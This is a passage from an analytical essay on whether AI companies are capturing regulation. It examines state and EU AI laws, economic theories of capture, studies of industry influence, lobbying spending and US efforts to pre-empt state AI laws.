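| SB 1047 | Elon Musk, head of xAI; Anthropic, with reservations, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Trade groups including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic and OpenAI, when Hochul signed it | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
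| EU code of practice | Signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral; xAI signed the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |

The prediction fails for SB 1047, the bill with the most demanding duties. Google, Meta and OpenAI, the clearest incumbents in 2024, opposed it. Anthropic and xAI were younger companies trying to catch up. Support became more common as the laws became weaker, which suggests that many companies wanted rules that cost little to follow. Anthropic's support is weak evidence about its motives, because a company that sincerely feared AI would also have supported these bills.

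The terms each side asked for are more informative. Anthropic praised the bill's exemptions for smaller companies in a letter reproduced in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. A company trying to overload start-ups with paperwork would probably want those exemptions removed.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to basing the law's heavier duties on a developer's size. They argued that the duties should depend on a model's risk, and cited DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful and possibly dangerous model. This is a reasonable argument about safety, and Newsom had made a similar one when he vetoed SB 1047. But their proposal would extend the heavier duties to more small developers, so on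 this provision the large companies' trade groups were asking for something closer to what Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting.

California's legislators changed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The higher threshold helped medium-sized developers, while the lower penalty and the loss of the audits helped the largest ones too. The industry had enough influence to weaken the law, but these changes did not make it harder on small competitors.

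New York's amendments had a similar effect. The original RAISE Act covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The amendments replaced the definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A new laboratory that had no sales but spent $300 million of investors' money on training would have faced the full duties under the original Act, but faces only the lighter ones under the amended Act. Such laboratories are probably the newcomers most able to challenge the leaders.

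### How the laws could still protect incumbents

A fixed threshold can gradually cover companies it was never meant for. Suppose that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price of compute falls by 30% a year. After five years the same run would cost about $17 million, and many more companies could afford it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that today's thresholds will eventually reach firms that may be unable to comply. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

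SB 53's revenue test limits this problem, because a small company that crosses the compute threshold still has only the lighter duties. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change them, although an early version of the bill would have let the attorney general do so. If small developers began to fall under the heavier duties and the leading companies lobbied against raising the thresholds, that would be much better evidence that the law protects those companies than their support for the original law.

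Licensing is a stronger barrier because a regulator can refuse permission and keep a competitor out altogether. Sacks's "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would be an agency that makes developers queue for testing and approval. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates such an agency, and a developer can publish its report on the same day it releases the model.

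The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, comes closest to requiring a licence. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details and must be renewed every two years. The bill does not describe any test of whether a model is safe enough to approve.

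How those costs are divided could matter more than the filing. The bill requires developers to pay "pro rata" but does not specify whether their shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million, a minor cost even for the smallest company, at 0.2% of its revenue. However, New York's financial regulator can write further rules as it thinks necessary, a broad power that California's law does not give its agencies. It could therefore make the system stricter without another vote in the legislature.

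Laws can also make one company's existing practices mandatory for others. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, and the law's findings also state that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice. The extra cost to those companies is therefore small, while a newcomer has to write a framework from scratch. Anthropic also said that the law would create a level playing field, meaning that competitors could no longer gain an advantage by cutting back on safety and disclosure, but this effect could also be described as raising rivals' costs.

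For now this advantage is probably slight. SB 53 requires developers to describe their methods but does not prescribe specific tests, and newcomers can copy from the frameworks that the leaders have to publish. The risk would grow if regulators began to treat the leaders' most expensive tests as the minimum. The law already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the leading companies strongly influence what those are.

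### Ball's alternative to a central regulator

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who favours some governance of frontier AI, thinks a single government regulator is the wrong institution for it. He argues that governments are unlikely to keep up with such a fast-changing technology. He also objects on grounds of political economy, the study of how interests and incentives shape what governments do.

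Ball would instead have the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete with one another on cost, technical standards and how they checked compliance. A newcomer that one body treated unfairly could go to another, so an incumbent would find it harder to block competitors by capturing a single regulator.

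One objection is that developers would choose the body with the weakest requirements. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom and proposes safeguards against it. The government would also have to decide which bodies to authorise, giving companies another decision to influence. If certification were expensive, the protection from lawsuits could also favour large firms, which could afford it, while uncertified competitors would still face claims that could bankrupt them.

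Kahn defends ordinary regulation by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants, which have to follow many rules. Large chains probably find this easier than small restaurants do, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant is far cheaper to open than a frontier laboratory. Losing even one or two competitors would also matter much more in an industry with only a handful.

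Ball also thinks that laws should target frontier companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models constantly and some of the most important improvements now come after the initial training. But the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics could miss small companies with influential models, while covering large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Covering those large companies could affect competition, since an established company with money to spare could plausibly challenge the leading laboratories. SB 53 compromises by using thresholds for both compute and revenue.

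### Agreements to slow down

Companies can also restrict competition without a law, by agreeing to do so among themselves. Brock reported that in September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for the leading companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that the companies could hold talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, featured the accusation that suspending antitrust law would let the companies form a cartel.

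A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition, usually by raising prices or restricting output. An agreement to slow down restricts the supply of better models, and it could make the companies richer even if AI posed no danger. Suppose that two laboratories could each spend $10 billion on a new model, and that a laboratory which does so alone takes $15 billion of business from the other. With these invented numbers, the payoffs in billions of dollars are:

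| | Laboratory B trains | Laboratory B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory A trains** | A: −10, B: −10 | A: +5, B: −15 |
| **Laboratory A waits** | A: −15, B: +5 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Each laboratory does better by training, whatever the other does, so both spend $10 billion and neither gains any business. Both would prefer an agreement to wait, but their customers would then lose the better models. If those models were dangerous, the agreement might also prevent a disaster. An outsider would see the same agreement in either case, so the companies' savings don't show whether they are sincere about safety.

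Asking for an antitrust waiver isn't very informative either, because companies with a sincere safety plan would have good reason to want legal protection. US courts have been unsympathetic to companies that restrict competition in the name of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as a way to prevent dangerously cheap work. But courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and several chief executives expressing the same opinion in public is not enough by itself.

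Ball suggests that the government or a private governing body could reduce the legal risk without a waiver by acting as an intermediary, so that developers could share safety information through it instead of dealing directly with one another.

The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of its purpose than the companies' statements. A limit on the most capable models restricts the leaders first and lets other developers catch up, whereas an agreement on prices, or on which customers each company serves, would have no plausible safety purpose. If developers could exceed the limit once they had adequate safeguards, and the leading companies judged whether newcomers' safeguards were adequate, they could keep newcomers out indefinitely. An independent body that applied published tests would make this harder.

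A sincere safety agreement would probably have to cover outsiders eventually, because a competitor that ignored the limit could build the dangerous model anyway. A cartel also needs to control outsiders, who could otherwise take its customers. Asking the government to bind every developer is therefore consistent with either motive. A rule that stopped newcomers from building models the leaders already sold would be more suspicious.

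## How companies influence AI rules, and how to tell when a regulator is captured

Companies in every industry try to influence the rules they must follow, and regulators often need companies' knowledge. Some of this influence improves the rules. Influence becomes regulatory capture when it turns the rules against the public interest, but scholars have disagreed for half a century about how much proof a claim of capture needs.

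### Stigler's theory

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", although governments usually say that they regulate to protect the public. Scholars now identify Stigler with the idea of "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

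Stigler argued that an industry can benefit from the government's power to compel people, which companies lack. It can use this power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes for its product or fix prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, because newcomers would otherwise share the benefits. By his account, American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, except that refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

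He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, so he expected tighter limits where rail journeys were shorter. Data from 48 states fitted this prediction. Limits were also looser where more farmers owned trucks and where the roads were better. The link with better roads would also be expected if governments served the public, since good roads can bear heavier vehicles.

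Stigler's article only partly supports the idea that regulation helps the largest firms. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, and so got more than their share of the benefits. Under the oil programme, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8% for the largest. California similarly places lighter duties on small AI developers.

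An essay in ProMarket, an online publication about competition and regulation, praises Stigler's article but says its most famous line claims too much. Stigler's advice to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it is a bigger problem for anyone looking for warning signs. The economist Roger Noll objected that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence that a regulator has been captured.

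### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote Noll's objection and propose a much stricter standard. By their definition, an industry has captured regulation when its own deliberate actions consistently turn the rules, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

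1. Define the public interest specifically enough that others could show the definition to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Much of the classic evidence fails the third part. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to see things as the railways did. The letter shows only that one well-placed lawyer expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

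Other researchers found that American safety and environmental rules had cost small firms more than large ones, and concluded that the rules were a way to harm rivals. Carpenter and Moss regard this as a huge leap from a statistical association. The same objection applies to the GDPR studies, which don't show that large firms obtained the law to hurt small ones.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, which they expect to be common, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. This is a reason to repair the rule rather than repeal it. Under strong capture, industry influence does so much damage that the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it entirely.

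They argue that capture can also weaken regulation. They call this corrosive capture and say that most of the recent allegations are of this kind. Stigler worried about industries that acquired rules to keep competitors out. A company that persuades officials not to enforce a safety rule may gain power over the public without gaining any over its competitors, who save money too. Evidence of corrosive capture in AI therefore doesn't show that the industry is becoming more concentrated.

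Defining the public interest is often the hardest part of the test. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars have not found an objective way to identify capture because the usual definitions depend on value judgements. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the laws that elected representatives have passed. This works well when an agency ignores those laws, but less well when companies have persuaded the legislature to change them.

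Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, since companies can hide what they did. Even the case they think comes closest to meeting it, the regulator of American airlines, lacks clear proof of the third part. The standard is also better suited to judging past cases than to giving early warning, because the damage may be permanent by the time historians can open the archives. An observer who can establish the first two parts but not the third still has some evidence of capture.

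### What AI policy experts saw

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how the industry influences US policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked at a company developing general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks.

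The interviews show that the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to apply to AI. Experts named preventing harm as a goal of regulation in 15 interviews. They also named 13 other goals, including innovation, transparency, competitiveness and community empowerment, but none of these came up in more than seven interviews. A rule that delayed a new model by six months might help prevent harm but damage competitiveness, so two experts could agree on what a company did and disagree about whether it amounted to capture.

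Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that pursued some goals and neglected others. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said AI developers weren't trying to protect a market because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully. That second reason no longer holds, since Anthropic now earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

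The table gives the most common channels of influence and the number of interviews in which experts called each one important.

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the US a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research on AI |
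| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how models were trained |
| Status | 7 | Presenting the people who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most of these channels are legal, and several are hard to tell apart from ordinary political participation. A company can set the agenda simply by proposing something first. In 2023, Anthropic published its own safety policy and leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Some of the experts thought these companies were setting the terms for later laws. California's SB 53 later made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, but legislators might have copied the practice because it was sensible. One interviewee, a former congressional staff member, thought large companies might also want such laws to raise their rivals' costs.

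Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their work that capture has occurred. The number of interviews that mentioned a method of influence reflects what experts noticed, not how well the method worked. Agenda-setting may rank first because it happens in public, whereas few people outside a company would know about a private threat to an official. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of these jurisdictions was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

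### Counting signs of capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), tried to list the industry's methods more systematically. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. Drawing on these discussions and on research into tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical companies, the researchers identified 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

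- **Direct influence on policy** covers lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and economic threats against governments.
- **Conflicting involvement** includes officials who own shares in companies they regulate, and the "revolving door" through which people move between government and industry.
- **Market influence** includes setting technical standards without other interested groups and organising small firms to oppose a policy.
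- **Elusion of law** ranges from breaking or misinterpreting existing laws to bribery and retaliation against whistleblowers.
- **Epistemic and discourse influence** means shaping what people know and say about AI, for example by funding research, exaggerating what the technology can do or playing down its risks.

The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that experts had collected. The other 75 came from a Google News search covering three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The search returned more than 24,000 results. The researchers kept only articles from the news agency Reuters, which they chose for its reliability, then narrowed these down by headline and took a sample.

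They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, but the two sets of articles gave very different results:

| | Collected by experts (25) | Reuters (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |

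Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles that experts collected, but in only two of the 75 from Reuters. These counts don't measure how common lobbying is, because the experts deliberately gathered stories about regulation and attempts to influence it, while a news agency covering a summit reports mainly what happened there. The overall share also depends on the mix of sources. If the researchers had used equal numbers from each, about 21% of the articles would have included lobbying, instead of 12%.

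Two members of the team labelled each article independently. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. An exact match is hard to reach with 27 mechanisms to choose from and several in many articles, but a complete mismatch in about a third of cases suggests that the categories are hard to apply. For example, one annotator classified a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, and the other did not. Each pair then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This probably removed many mistakes, but a different team might not have arrived at the same 249 instances.

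The categories are also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company can breach copyright without influencing any regulator. Another mechanism, "playing victim", means publicly complaining that rules are unfair, and such complaints are sometimes justified. The researchers found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles, but this is weak evidence of capture because they had selected articles about AI regulation. Companies would probably be complaining, lobbying or arguing with regulators in most such articles, whether or not they were winning.

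Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the research, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, quotes the team as saying that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. Yet the researchers conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. That may be right, but the news articles don't establish it. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of things to investigate. If officials own shares in a company they regulate, for example, an investigator can check what those officials decided and whether the company gained.

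### Evidence in public comments

US federal agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments when they propose a rule. A company could exploit this by sending so much technical material that officials come to depend on it, which legal scholars call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal consultations on AI. They collected 13,698 comments, removed short, duplicate and unreadable ones, and used AI models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

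Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. At the same length, a comment from a university or a civil society organisation contained more than nine, and one from a trade association nearly seven. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. Most self-citations came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

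These results are evidence against one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with references. They are much weaker evidence about whether companies have an information advantage. A developer's most valuable knowledge, such as how its models behave in unpublished tests, has no public source to cite. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about companies withholding this kind of information, and a short comment with few references is consistent with such withholding.

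Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments affected regulators, because many of the consultations haven't led to a rule. Some earlier studies of other industries found that businesses had more influence than other groups over final rules. But another, of 854 federal rules, found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court. Comments are also the public part of the process, so a company that wants to keep a request quiet would probably make it elsewhere.

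### The EU's Code of Practice

Europe is a better place to apply the three-part test, because the EU has passed a broad AI law and then published guidance for following it and amendments to it. Companies were active from the beginning. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with the industry. Other interviewees described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute thresholds so that fewer models would face the strictest duties.

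The best-known lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. He argued for a provision that would have exempted the company. This is a clear example of the revolving door, but Mistral was a newcomer trying to compete with much larger American developers. If he had succeeded, the law might have been weaker and the market less concentrated.

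Thirteen independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, with contributions from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The companies it would apply to also had separate workshops with the experts.

Carpenter's suggestion works well here for the first part of the test, because the Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. A Code that ignored any of these would depart from the public interest as the legislature defined it.

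The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third, from March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights into a list that companies could choose whether to consider. Birhane and colleagues, citing critics who wrote in 2025, say that the Code became weaker at each stage until human rights protections were optional. The final text, published in July 2025, partly reversed this by requiring companies that sign it to consider fundamental rights when they look for possible systemic risks in a model. However, only four risks are compulsory in every assessment: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Policy moved in the direction that critics feared, but less far than the third draft suggested.

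The third part is the weakest, because Birhane and colleagues mention that the industry took part in the drafting but don't trace any particular change to a company's request. The experts might have shortened the compulsory list because researchers have better tests for dangerous biological knowledge than for discrimination across a whole society. To settle this, an investigator would have to compare companies' written submissions with each draft and find out what the companies said in the workshops. Meta refused to sign, so any influence the companies had did not satisfy all of them.

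The Code's legal status also limits what anyone could gain by capturing it. The Commission presents the Code as a practical way to comply, comparable to an official technical standard. But according to the European Parliament researchers' timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only official standards give a company a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A company that follows a weak provision of the Code could therefore still breach the Act, so this would be weak capture at worst.

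### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

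The table shows the main changes.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for certain systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
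| Ban on tools that create fake nude images of real people | None | December 2026 |

The companies therefore got a delay of 16 months for some high-risk systems and 12 months for others. The duties for general-purpose models, which bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most directly, took effect on time. If the leading AI developers had been directing the process, they would probably have wanted those duties delayed instead.

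The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into specific procedures, weren't ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from the two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026 and covers quality management systems, the source of the largest fixed costs in the earlier dispute over what the Act would cost. The rest are still unfinished. Some countries also hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), says the postponement is meant to prevent legal uncertainty, and that the amendments help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

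This explanation is plausible, partly because the standards bodies had already missed their first deadline when the companies wrote their letter. Without standards, every company would have had to work out for itself what the Act required, which would have been hardest for small firms without legal departments. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the policy scholar Philip Haynes, the Omnibus also simplifies the obligations of smaller organisations. So the Omnibus is poor evidence that Europe is writing rules to protect large firms.

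The delay could still be corrosive capture. People who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for the Act's protection, while the companies that sell the software save money. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call for simplification. The delay resembles what the companies requested and came soon after they requested it. But the Commission would have faced the same missing standards without their letter, so the resemblance only modestly raises the probability that the companies caused the delay.

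People also disagree about whether the delay harmed the public. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought the EU more time. She thinks the Omnibus did too little for companies, whereas Birhane and colleagues saw the call to simplify the Act as a sign of capture. Carpenter's method doesn't easily show who is right, because the same institutions that passed the original law voted to change it. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation approved by elected representatives is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency acting alone, although their definition of capture also covers legislatures.

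The standards may be the best place to look for the industry's influence. Companies can afford to send more experts than civil society groups can to the committees that write them, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing that work. If so, the industry could have helped cause the delay that the Commission gave as its reason for the postponement. One person's suspicion in early 2024 is weak evidence, and many companies would benefit from clear standards sooner. But the committees' attendance lists, objections and missed deadlines would show who held up the work. If the companies responsible then asked for another postponement because the standards were late, they would come much closer to meeting the third part of the test.

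## Lobbying, election spending and the attempt to override state AI laws in the United States

American companies must disclose much of what they spend on lobbying and elections, so observers can compare that spending with the legislation that followed. Pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, is a good test case because some of the AI industry's largest donors have campaigned for it since 2025, and each attempt and its result are public.

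### Federal lobbying

The table gives seven companies' spending on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures for Amazon and Google come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The other 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The quarterly figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

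| Company | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | – | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | – | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Published totals differ depending on which filings they include. Issue One's 2025 total for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is $16.6 million, and it probably counts more of the group's filings than other totals do.

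Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That growth rate implies that they spent $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' unrounded figures behind the table add up to $4.4 million, so the increase is more reliable than the dollar totals.

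These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out that Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and copyright. Companies don't have to report how much they spend on each subject, so Meta's $26.3 million is an upper limit on its AI lobbying, and the true figure could be far lower.

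Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, which is the closest figure to a total for AI alone. It excludes lobbying that companies report themselves, but may include money for other subjects, because many filings list several issues under one fee. The search terms also included robotics, self-driving cars and smart glasses. Some of the money came from opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights and paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

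These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's second-quarter spending amounts to about $8 million a year, roughly 0.01% of the $65 billion a year it was earning in August. A company would spend that much for even a small chance of improving one law, so a rise in lobbying is weak evidence of how much influence it expects to gain.

Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and the Trump administration approved sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is weak evidence that the lobbying worked, because restrictions on those sales gave Nvidia a much better reason to lobby. Its spending would probably have risen whether or not it changed the decision.

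### The attempts to override state laws

In the first half of 2025, the technology industry pushed for a provision in President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in those six months, on this and many other subjects. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not pass that version either.

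Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

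State AI laws stay in force despite the order unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, so Issue One overstated its effect by calling it a moratorium on AI regulation and one of the industry's biggest wins. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to do this either. By late November neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling on the question.

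Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, although legislators had already amended the Act once and may have had their own doubts about it. If they did, lobbying totals leave out this pressure, because it came from a government department and a company's lawyers.

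In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for national rules, which the 2025 moratorium had lacked. Developers of frontier models would have had to prepare risk plans before release. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year.

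The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three existing state laws on frontier developers.

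In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers related to catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Coverage would depend on how much a developer invests in AI research, and duties would vary by size. A start-up with little revenue but billions of dollars from investors could therefore face substantial duties, whereas California's SB 53, which uses a revenue test, gives it only light ones.

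Some of the federal duties would be strict. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies could be fined up to $10 million per day for each violation. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company that wanted pre-emption only to escape regulation would therefore be poorly served by the federal rules, if officials used their power.

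| Proposal | Effect on state laws | National rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No state regulation of AI for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal funds | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Risk plans and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on developers in three areas | Disclosure, audits, incident reports and emergency restrictions |
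| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Overrides only laws weaker than the national one | The FRONTIER Act's rules as a minimum |

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Democrats won control of Congress in November, which changed the bargaining. Later that month, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one.

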